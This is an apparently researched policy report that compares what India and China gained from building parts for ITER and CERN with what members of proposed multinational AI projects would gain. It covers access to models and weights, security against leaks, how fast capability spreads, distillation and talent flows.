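India began fusion research in 1982, and the Institute for Plasma Research built both of the country's main tokamaks, Aditya and SST-1. Aditya received a major upgrade in 2016. SST-1 has superconducting magnets and is meant for long pulses, but both machines have held a plasma for only a few hundred milliseconds. The institute also commissioned a small spherical tokamak in 2026. *India's nuclear journey* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September of that year the institute started up a new microwave system of up to 400 kilowatts to heat the plasma in SST-1.

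Physicists at the institute have proposed a much larger machine, SST-Bharat. In Shaastra's *India needs a national fusion energy mission* (2025), the institute's director, Dinesh Aswal, estimated that it would cost 200 to 250 billion rupees (about 2.3 to 2.9 billion dollars) and take about ten years to build. It is meant to produce about 170 megawatts and could test a hybrid design, in which neutrons from fusion cause fission in a surrounding layer of thorium or uranium. A demonstration reactor producing 250 megawatts of electricity would follow around 2060.

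Aswal called ITER "our global classroom" and SST-Bharat "our local workshop", but India has not yet funded SST-Bharat. In March 2022 the government told parliament that it would decide on a domestic reactor after ITER had produced a plasma. That would now be 2034 at the earliest.

The government has since become more active. In January 2026 the power ministry appointed a seven-member committee to draw up a roadmap for fusion power, and draft rules published later that year would license fusion reactors that use deuterium and tritium. Vijay points out that none of this is a funded programme to build a fusion power plant. Sputnik International's *India Unveils Its First Privately Developed Prototype Fusion Reactor* (2026) reports that the company Pranos Fusion has unveiled an experimental tokamak called Pragya, though there is no sign that it grew out of India's work for ITER.

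### The dispute over cash

Bigot said in June 2021 that India was consistently making its in-kind contribution of components but not its cash payments, according to Lokmat Times' *India not fulfilling in-cash contribution for ITER fusion reactor* (2021). The ITER Organization needs this money to assemble and install the parts that members send.

The table shows what the government reported in Department of Atomic Energy's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2022), converted to billions of rupees.

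| Financial year | Allocated to ITER-India | Paid to ITER in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 4.31 | None |
| 2018–19 | 4.43 | 0.97 |
| 2019–20 | 6.25 | 0.46 |
| 2020–21 | 5.66 | 1.81 |
| 2021–22 | 6.20 | 2.45 |

The allocations for these five years add up to 26.8 billion rupees, more than the cabinet approved for the whole project in 2007, although prices had risen a good deal since then. The cash payments add up to 5.7 billion. In April 2022 a member of parliament alleged that India owed ITER more than 10 billion rupees in cash. The government's reply, the Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of ITER Project* (2022), neither confirmed nor denied this. The table confirms that India paid nothing in 2017–18 and much more in the last two years. Agencies reported in April 2026 that India would contribute 7.45 billion rupees, according to the Times of Oman's *India contributes ₹745 crore to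 multi-country International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2026), but it is unclear how much of this is cash.

India's late cash payments matter less for national capacity than late components would have, because the money for components goes to Indian factories. The late payments can still hurt Indian firms indirectly, since some now earn money from assembling the reactor.

Members of parliament also complained that India had only 25 staff at ITER when it could have had 100, and was losing valuable experience. The figure of 25 was close to the number of regular staff, which was about 22 in 2022, or about 2 percent of the total, although India bears 9 percent of the construction cost. But the figure did not include about 150 Indian project associates, 60 percent of all ITER's associates. Some of them came from private companies, which can use their experience when they return.

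### Why China has more to show for it

India and China joined ITER on the same terms but are now in very different positions.

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main ITER parts | Cryostat, shielding, cooling and cryogenic systems | Magnet conductor, coils, feeders and supports |
| Lead manufacturers | Companies | State fusion institutes |
| Longest plasma at home | A few hundred milliseconds | 1,066 seconds |
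| Next tokamak | SST-Bharat, proposed | BEST, under assembly |
| Fusion money per year | 230 to 290 million dollars for SST-Bharat, if approved | About 1.5 billion dollars in total |

SST-Bharat would cost each year about three times India's reported 2026 contribution to ITER, and less than a fifth of what press reports say China spends on fusion. The last row is only a rough guide, because it compares one proposed machine with a whole national programme.

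Absorptive capacity explains part of the difference. China's researchers have far more experience of running long plasmas, so they should learn more from ITER's experiments when these begin. Shishir Deshpande, who had signed the cryostat contract for ITER-India, warned at a conference in 2018 that India had to keep up its own fusion research to benefit from ITER (Deshpande 2018, *India's Quest for Fusion Energy & Road to ITER*).

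But it doesn't explain the companies well. L&T already had a huge forge and decades of experience with nuclear components when it took on the cryostat. China had no qualified superconducting strand of its own when it made its first conductor sample, so it started with less capacity in that field and gained more.

The larger difference is that, after delivery, engineers in Hefei can move from ITER parts to BEST, while L&T has no equivalent customer in India. SST-Bharat would need large steel vessels, which L&T could presumably make, but nobody has ordered the machine, so the company can't use what it learned on it. Aswal's complaint that Indian companies have been vendors and should become co-developers is about the same problem. A company that joins after others have finished the design learns how to make a part but not why it has that shape.

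India's government has a strong demand for nuclear technology, but mostly for fission. It aims for 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. Nuclear Engineering International's *India extends tax break for nuclear buildout* reports that the 2026–27 budget raised funding for nuclear research projects by 88 percent to 24.1 billion rupees, of which two-thirds went to the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory. China, by contrast, has named fusion as a future growth industry in its latest five-year plan (Sharma, 2026, *How is L&T playing a big role in creating a miniature Sun*). India's choice is reasonable because it needs electricity soon and fission plants already work, but it leaves the ITER suppliers without a domestic market for their fusion work.

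### Equipment for the LHC

India's earlier work for CERN is a second test of whether a country learns by making parts itself. CERN normally buys equipment by tender, but its arrangement with India resembled ITER's. Under a protocol signed in 1996, when India was not a member, Indian laboratories agreed to supply equipment and expert staff for the LHC. Bhanage, Dwivedi and colleagues report in *Indian Participation in LHC, SPL and CTF-3 Projects at CERN, Switzerland* that the agreed value rose from 34 million to 60 million Swiss francs. CERN counted half of this as India's contribution and credited the other half to a fund that helped pay for Indian scientists' stays in Geneva.

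The Raja Ramanna Centre for Advanced Technology, a state laboratory in Indore, led the work. Its engineers designed the jacks that support the LHC's main magnets, which each weigh more than 32 tonnes and must be positioned to within 50 micrometres. Indian industry made 7,080 of the jacks under the laboratory's supervision. India also supplied about 1,800 small superconducting magnets that correct the beam, and the centre set up its own coil-winding and low-temperature test facilities for them. In 2003 production was running ahead of plan, according to CERN Courier's *…while correction coils proceed at full speed* (2003). About 100 Indian specialists worked in CERN's magnet test hall between 2001 and 2007.

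India seems to have reused more of its CERN work at home than of its work on the ITER cryostat. *Indian Participation in LHC and a Glimpse of the Road Ahead* (Sahni, 2008) describes how the Indore laboratory went on to build power equipment for a new CERN accelerator and to develop parts for superconducting accelerators with Fermilab and SLAC in the United States. CERN also gave Indian laboratories used accelerator equipment, including a section they planned to use to accelerate electrons. Sahni worked for the laboratories he was praising, and many of the projects were still at the prototype stage, so his talk is better evidence of their plans than of their achievements. But these laboratories design and run accelerators themselves, so they had a use for their skills that L&T does not have for its own in fusion.

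One company may have supplied both CERN and ITER. Sahni names ATL of Bangalore as a maker of the jacks, and this is probably Avasarala Technologies, which later made shielding plates for ITER. If so, it moved from one international project to another, as some of CERN's European suppliers did.

India did all of this without being a member of CERN. According to The Hindu, it became an associate member only on 16 January 2017, with an initial contribution of 11.5 million francs a year and no vote in the council. Business Standard reported that Gianotti, then CERN's Director-General, presented the right to win orders directly as an improvement on supplying goods in kind.

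That is true for sales but less clearly true for learning. Under the 1996 protocol, Indian laboratories had an agreed list of difficult equipment to develop, while CERN's tenders favour firms that already know how to make the product. There seems to be no published total of the contracts Indian firms have won since 2017.

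## What proposals for a joint AI project would give their members

China's factories learned from ITER, and India's laboratories from CERN, by making difficult equipment themselves. Most proposals for a joint AI project would instead let members use the AI models it trains, and perhaps give them a share of its profits. A country that can use a model but not train one gains little national capacity, because it still needs the project. Several proposals would also restrict members' own work on the most advanced models, and their safeguards are meant to prevent the spread of know-how that CERN's and ITER's members hoped for.

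### The proposals and who may join

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described two international bodies that would do AI work themselves. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them, especially to countries that private companies serve badly. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and ITER, would research how to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wanted the Safety Project to have many members eventually, but thought the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

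Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much stricter arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The United States and China could lead MAGIC, and every country could join.

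Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a joint project of the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He thinks the technology has too much military value and the risk of espionage is too high. He prefers a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies, similar to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter.

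*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European project. Its first members would be the EU and the other countries of the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as partial members.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) look beyond Europe to "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that probably cannot build the most advanced models alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Their group includes researchers from Europe, Canada and Korea, and a former chief scientific adviser to India's government.

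The research organisation Forethought models its proposal on an international satellite organisation rather than a physics project. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how that organisation worked. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty based on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help to supply the world's chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

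| Design | Members | What they receive | Own frontier models | Main barrier to leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' Collaborative | Many, perhaps without hostile states | Affordable access, education, infrastructure | No ban | Limits on membership and on movement of models |
| MAGIC | Any country | Scientific results, later economic gains | Illegal above a size limit | Secrecy and vetting |
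| Belfield's partnership | United States and democratic allies | Access to models, possibly copies | Project gets the best chips first | Security run by the United States |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Europe and Canada, others in part | Votes, research, licences | No ban | Tiers of access |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Nine founders, then others | Votes, profits, access, chips | Need approval above a size limit | Models split among founders |

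### What Intelsat shared

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed its interim agreements in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite a year later and covered the whole world by 1969. According to Forethought, the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries, which a private American network would probably have neglected.

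Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange they received satellite links, a return on their investment, the right to run their own ground stations, and free access to all the organisation's inventions, technical data and information. Their firms received contracts in proportion to each country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This was a weaker form of juste retour than ITER's fixed division of the work. COMSAT, a company the American government had set up, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

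The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent, so the United States could not make them without some European support.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but realised that their technology was too far behind. They caught up quickly. France and Germany launched a communications satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket in 1974, Europe's Ariane launcher first flew in 1979, and the regional network Eutelsat was operating by 1982. The technical information shared through Intelsat may have helped, but the dates alone don't show this, because European governments were already doing satellite research through their own joint organisation. Forethought does not trace any European satellite to what Intelsat shared.

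Limits on national programmes can weaken, as Intelsat's did. The interim agreements did not allow regional systems. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, included a procedure for setting them up and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Both sides had expected Europe's bargaining position to improve as its technology did. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

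Forethought suggests giving only a small group of founders full access to the AI technology. AI will have more military uses than communications satellites, so governments will be less willing to share it, and export-control law may stop them even when they agree to share it. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information about military satellites because of American arms-export rules. Forethought also wants some benefits to reach non-members, so that they do not fall too far behind.

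The draft treaty moves further from Intelsat's openness. The organisation would own all the intellectual property its work produced, including the models, and the treaty does not list access to technical information among members' benefits.

### From access to know-how

The weakest form of access to a model is an API, which lets users send requests to a model on somebody else's computers. Companies can build products on it, but they lose the model if the owner cuts the connection. A copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much more useful because anyone with the copy and enough computing power can run and adapt the model. But a country that has the weights still needs chips and people who have trained large models to train the next one.

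Forethought's draft offers API access to members, and to non-members that stay within its limit on training and do not attack members. Members would also receive votes, profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Non-members in good standing would share 10 percent of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. Because the project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the models, engineers from a founding member such as New Zealand might never work on them.

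Belfield considers giving members either API access or model weights. If members received weights, the partnership would send a model to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt it and sell access to it. He compares this with sending low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. In the F-35 programme, how much a country pays affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. An AI partnership organised this way could give allied firms some of the practice that ITER's suppliers gained, but the United States would make the final decisions and have the most access.

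The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a warning about such terms. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to it, but had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

Under the Centre for Future Generations plan, companies' access to the institution's models would change as the models improved. The institution would at first publish its models for anyone to use. If a model became too dangerous to publish, qualified firms could license the weights in return for helping to fund research. The institution would keep the weights of the most dangerous models, so members would have the least direct control over these. It would sell access to them and perhaps share the revenue among its members.

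The same plan openly relies on scientists and engineers taking techniques back to their home institutions, as they did from CERN. It would spread less sensitive research and computing centres across Europe so that more countries could share in the money. The think tank opposes giving governments much influence over how the institution funds its programmes, because they might favour projects that help their own industries. Limiting their influence would avoid ITER's duplication, but members would not be guaranteed practice in making difficult parts, whereas ITER's members were.

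Ho and colleagues pay the most attention to absorptive capacity. They argue that, besides access to AI, poorer countries would need education, infrastructure and local companies that could use it, and they doubt that an AI project would help more than existing development programmes. Their Safety Project would publish findings that make AI safer. Members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which resembles ITER's rules on research results.

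MAGIC's members would first receive scientific advances, such as medical treatments, and later a share of the economic gains from more general systems. Hausenloy and colleagues also want staff from many countries, but selection would also depend on expertise and security checks.

Martinet and colleagues see independence as the main benefit. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks data theft, restrictions on service and bad terms of trade, but one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. They propose pooling computing power and the early stage of training, which members could then build on. They also believe a project with enough resources could "call home" leading researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available at home, since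 it includes a Canadian who has spent her whole career in California. Many people who trained at CERN also stayed abroad, and a researcher in a well-paid American job may be harder to attract.

### Whether members could keep their own programmes

CERN and ITER never asked members to give up national research, and Chinese engineers who made parts for ITER could go on to work on reactors at home. Some of the AI proposals would rule out such national work on the most advanced models.

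MAGIC's members would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computation everywhere else, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the rule. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the proposed limit. The limit would have to fall over time as researchers learned to get more from each operation. Developers could continue to train narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

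Forethought's draft sets a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, which the organisation could change later. A member could train a larger model only with the organisation's approval, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. A non-member that ignored the limit would lose its benefits and its AI-related trade with the members. Countries could still build strong models of their own, at least until the frontier moved well beyond the limit.

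Belfield would not ban national or private projects. If the partnership went well, chip makers would sell it their newest chips first, possibly exclusively for a time. When the next generation arrived, the partnership could pass its old chips to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. Members could then train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield acknowledges that the arrangement might reduce the number of projects at the frontier from about four to one, leaving less room for competing approaches.

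### Written safeguards against leaks

CERN has to publish its results, while MAGIC would tightly restrict access to its research. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a site with no connection to the internet, where staff would know only what they needed for their own work. Staff would go through background checks, have their private lives monitored, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. A non-compete clause would stop them from working on similar projects after they left. Such a clause at CERN would have stopped Wang Yifang from building detectors in Beijing after training there. MAGIC would also check its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

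Belfield would put the computers in the United States and have American security agencies protect them. He warns that strict security could mean citizenship requirements, travel limits and checks on whether staff have family in hostile states, which would make hiring harder and research slower. He considers an allied project more secure than a private company but less secure than a purely national project. His cautionary example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

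The Centre for Future Generations proposes an institution that would divide its research by sensitivity. Full members would have votes and access to the most secure models. Partial members could use cloud products and join non-sensitive basic research. The institution could also refuse companies from full-member countries if they had worrying links to governments it did not trust. This design allows more exchange than MAGIC, but it depends on deciding early which research is dangerous.

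The safeguards in Forethought's draft are meant to protect against the project's largest member as well as outsiders. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders one part, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could use the complete model. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but all the founding governments would have switches that could shut down the data centres. The voting rules are less clear. MacAskill's summary requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, including the release of weights, while the treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. The difference could matter a great deal to the United States' allies, because the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity.

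Ho and colleagues worry that researchers in a joint safety project could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how its developers trained it. They suggest giving people only the access their work requires. Researchers can use an API to test whether a model gives dangerous answers. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but an older model is often enough.

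### Should the ability spread?

Critics of broad membership doubt that a multilateral project could share powerful AI without also spreading dangerous uses of it. Ho and colleagues point out that the most capable systems may be general-purpose and easy to copy, so a model that helps find and repair weaknesses in a power grid could also help someone attack it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may directly conflict with security. Forethought's draft, which favours a joint project, also lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of having more participants than a purely American project.

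Even research that makes AI safer can spread dangerous abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same performance from a smaller, more predictable model. If it became public, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

Supporters answer that keeping the ability in very few hands is dangerous too. Forethought argues that it might be highly desirable to share some AI technologies to reduce the concentration of power, while restricting a small class that gives attackers an advantage. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make an arms race less dangerous, because a country that fell behind would have less to fear. Martinet and colleagues make a similar argument about dependence on American and Chinese models, but they want the ability to build frontier models for their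 own group of countries rather than for everyone.

Each side has a good point, but the compromise is difficult because a general-purpose model does not separate neatly into safe and dangerous parts. Forethought lists as an open question how to share safe technology while restricting dangerous technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join a ban on development outside the project but admit only a few people to the advanced research. That might satisfy a government that mainly fears AI, but one that wanted to build its own industry would give up a lot and learn little.

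Secrecy may achieve no more than a delay. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost 100 million dollars to train would cost about 1 million four years later. They suggest that a joint project could still use the delay, for example to prepare defences.

### Objections to the CERN comparison

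Several people who want a joint AI project think CERN is a poor model for it. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost, since the largest AI computers, like particle accelerators, are becoming too expensive for most institutions. But he objects that CERN and ITER are mainly scientific projects with few military uses, which makes it easier for rival states to work together on them. Forethought adds that AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses, so it suggests a body that would own a valuable service and pay its investors.

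MacAskill's 2026 draft builds on Intelsat rather than CERN. He still worries that any joint project could be slow and bureaucratic, make worse decisions than a well-regulated private industry, or concentrate too much power. The Centre for Future Generations keeps the CERN name for its proposal but takes much of the research structure from ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives programme directors a great deal of freedom and relies on outside teams rather than one large laboratory.

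### What governments have adopted

As of late 2026, no government seems to have adopted any of these designs by treaty or funded one on the scale it calls for. The EU has come closest in its public statements, with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen calling for a CERN for AI. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the Commission was considering 100 billion euros for AI research over five to seven years, with CERN as its inspiration.

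The existing programmes that the Centre for Future Generations described in early 2025 were much smaller than the institution it proposed. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups and academic researchers access to computers, but computing investment in each was capped at 400 million euros, enough for about 5,000 of the best Nvidia chips. Private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. The think tank estimated that its institution would need 30 to 35 billion euros in the first three years, at least 75 times the limit for one AI Factory.

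Countries outside the EU already pay to join some of its research. Canada agreed to contribute 99.3 million euros to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the United Kingdom takes part in EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The think tank recommends setting up a CERN for AI as a Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC. EU law already provides for this type of body, but EU governments would still have to agree on who could join and how much to pay.

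## Would membership spread AI capability to rival national programmes?

No joint AI project exists yet, so nobody can measure what its members would gain. Rival AI programmes already learn from each other quickly without one. The best models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by roughly three to seven months, whereas a supplier's first CERN order took three to seven years to affect its patents. Membership would speed up a national programme mainly if the country had enough computing power to use what it learned, and most members would have too little.

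### How fast AI capability spreads now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, but keep those of closed models private. To measure the lag, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score and checks how much earlier a closed model had reached the open model's score. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to beat it was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so the lag was about five months.

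These lags are approximate. Epoch AI's margins of error for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) overlap, so the Chinese model may have been just as good.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

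| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |

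Several observers think that public tests make trailing AI developers look closer to the leaders than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the estimated American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

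El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) takes the opposite view, reporting that Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test, building a website for an imaginary coffee shop cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. But most of the models tested built a fully working site, so the task was too easy to distinguish the strongest models. On a harder task, exploiting software flaws, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

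These estimates describe a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. The ability to use such models spreads much more widely, and companies such as Airbnb now run Chinese models on their own servers. But few countries have a company that can build a strong model.

### Trained people

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the skill of training frontier models is unwritten. The best clue is how quickly outsiders copy an advance from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. The missing know-how seems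 to have delayed good teams by months rather than years.

Copying an advance still takes experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from published results. A researcher returning home from a joint project would know which experiments had failed there, which could save a poorer laboratory a good deal of computing power.

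Researchers often change companies, and some have left OpenAI for Mistral in France, but far fewer Chinese researchers leave the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Some of those who went home hold important posts, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that top researchers who studied in China increasingly stay there to work. Perhaps new graduates stay in China while researchers already in the United States remain there.

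Pay is part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about 350,000 dollars a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company. Qian puts Chinese salaries at about an eighth of American ones, a much larger difference, perhaps because she compares a wider group of staff. She adds that a shortage of chips leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas. Similarly, physicists who trained at CERN had little reason to return to a country without a detector group.

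A joint project in the United States might therefore draw researchers away from its smaller members. Forethought lists access to other countries' talent as a reason for the United States to join. ITER's practice of borrowing staff from their home institutes would help limit this loss, although the researchers would still need chips when they returned.

### Contracts

Fair return is hard to apply when only a few firms can do the work. Belfield notes that each nuclear item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sensitive exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If a member has no firm that can make advanced chips, changing the bidding rules will not create one.

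Forethought's draft treaty would give the eight founders other than the United States 15 percent of the equity between them. If contracts were divided the same way, those countries would be owed 15 percent of the work. The Netherlands and Japan could supply machines and materials for making chips, but they can already do that. New Zealand would more likely supply electricity or buildings, and its firms would learn nothing about AI from that work. Forethought also suggests that governments could promise to buy large numbers of chips in advance to encourage Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC to expand, which would strengthen the existing suppliers.

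Training material is a more promising field for contracts. Developers increasingly train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. Each task needs an environment, such as a program to repair and tests to check the repair. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, the stage that includes this work, rose from about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. Developers pay outside firms for environments, and a German engineering company might learn a lot by building difficult ones with a joint project's researchers. CERN's suppliers learned most from similar contracts that involved joint development.

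Suppliers would also spread the project's methods to its rivals. ChinaTalk reports that companies often sell the newest AI training environments to other buyers months later, for much less. CERN's member states hoped for this kind of resale, but a joint AI project would probably forbid it.

### Own manufacture

Training adjusts all of a frontier model's weights together, so a country could not make one-ninth of the model at home and ship it for assembly, the way ITER members make coils. Forethought's plan would give each founder an encrypted part of the finished weights, but a government would learn nothing about training by storing its part.

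Members could divide some of the work by stage, with one preparing data, another building environments, and another testing the results. They could also share a base model and each do the later training themselves, much as Martinet and colleagues propose. This comes closest to ITER's model because each country would do a difficult job with its own staff. According to the figures Qian cites, however, pre-training, which produces the base model, will fall to about 7 percent of the two companies' computing by late 2026. If a joint project had similar costs, sharing the base model would save its members little, and each would still have to pay for the most expensive stage.

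That expense is also why the scheme could build capacity. China's first sample for ITER used American superconducting strand, but ITER made China qualify its own. A rule that each member must do some post-training would force it to buy chips and hire people, and both would remain after the project ended. No published proposal for a joint AI project seems to include such a rule.

### Shared know-how

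Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips the same day, whereas an engineer with the drawings of a superconducting coil still needs a factory that can wind it. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also warns that developers can never withdraw weights once they have published them.

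Weights don't show how the developer trained the model. A description of the training methods, which is only text and code, would be even easier to copy, but using it takes computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch doubts that better ideas can close a gap of that size, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and also copy their rivals' ideas.

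Distillation, which means training one model on another's responses to prompts, is the main way for poorer companies to catch up (CNAS, an American think tank, 2026). A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. In one set of experiments, a copy almost the same size as the original scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, against the original's 79.8, while the smallest copy scored 28.9.

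Distillation also works through an API, because a company that collects enough answers from a model can teach its own model some of the same skills. A country that uses an ITER magnet doesn't learn how to wind one. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers in this way, through over 16 million interactions. In September 2026 Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

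These are Anthropic's own counts of what it judged to be distillation, and it has a commercial interest in the issue. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that the industry widely accepts distillation. CNAS agrees that many companies distil legitimately, with the developer's permission.

### An illustrative example

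The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a joint project releases a new frontier model and a rival tries to match it. The rival faces two delays and can work through both at once, so it catches up when the longer one ends.

One is the time needed to learn how to make the model, which the example sets at seven months for an outsider, as in the AlphaFold 2 case. A member that receives the training methods on the day of release only has to complete a training run, which Epoch AI suggests takes three months.

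The other delay comes from having less computing power. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals. This advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. A rival with as much computing power as the project would not face this delay.

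| Rival | Delay from methods | Delay from computing | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample computing, outside the project | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Ample computing, member | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One-sixteenth of the computing, outside | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| One-sixteenth of the computing, member | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| One-sixteenth of the computing, outside and unable to distil | 7 | 13 | 13 |

Membership saves the rival with ample computing power four months and the one without it two weeks. The third row happens to match the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, and the last is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies.

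The result depends on the assumption that the delays overlap. If the rival had to learn the methods before it could start making up for its lack of chips, the delays would add up, and membership would save four months in both cases. But an outsider with little computing power would then be 13.5 months behind, about twice the gap Epoch AI measured. The example may also overstate the gain for a rival with ample computing power, because it would do its own research and might sometimes reach the frontier first.

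Most proposals would give members less than they get in the example. A member with only API access would learn no more about methods than an outsider with the same access, so membership would save it nothing.

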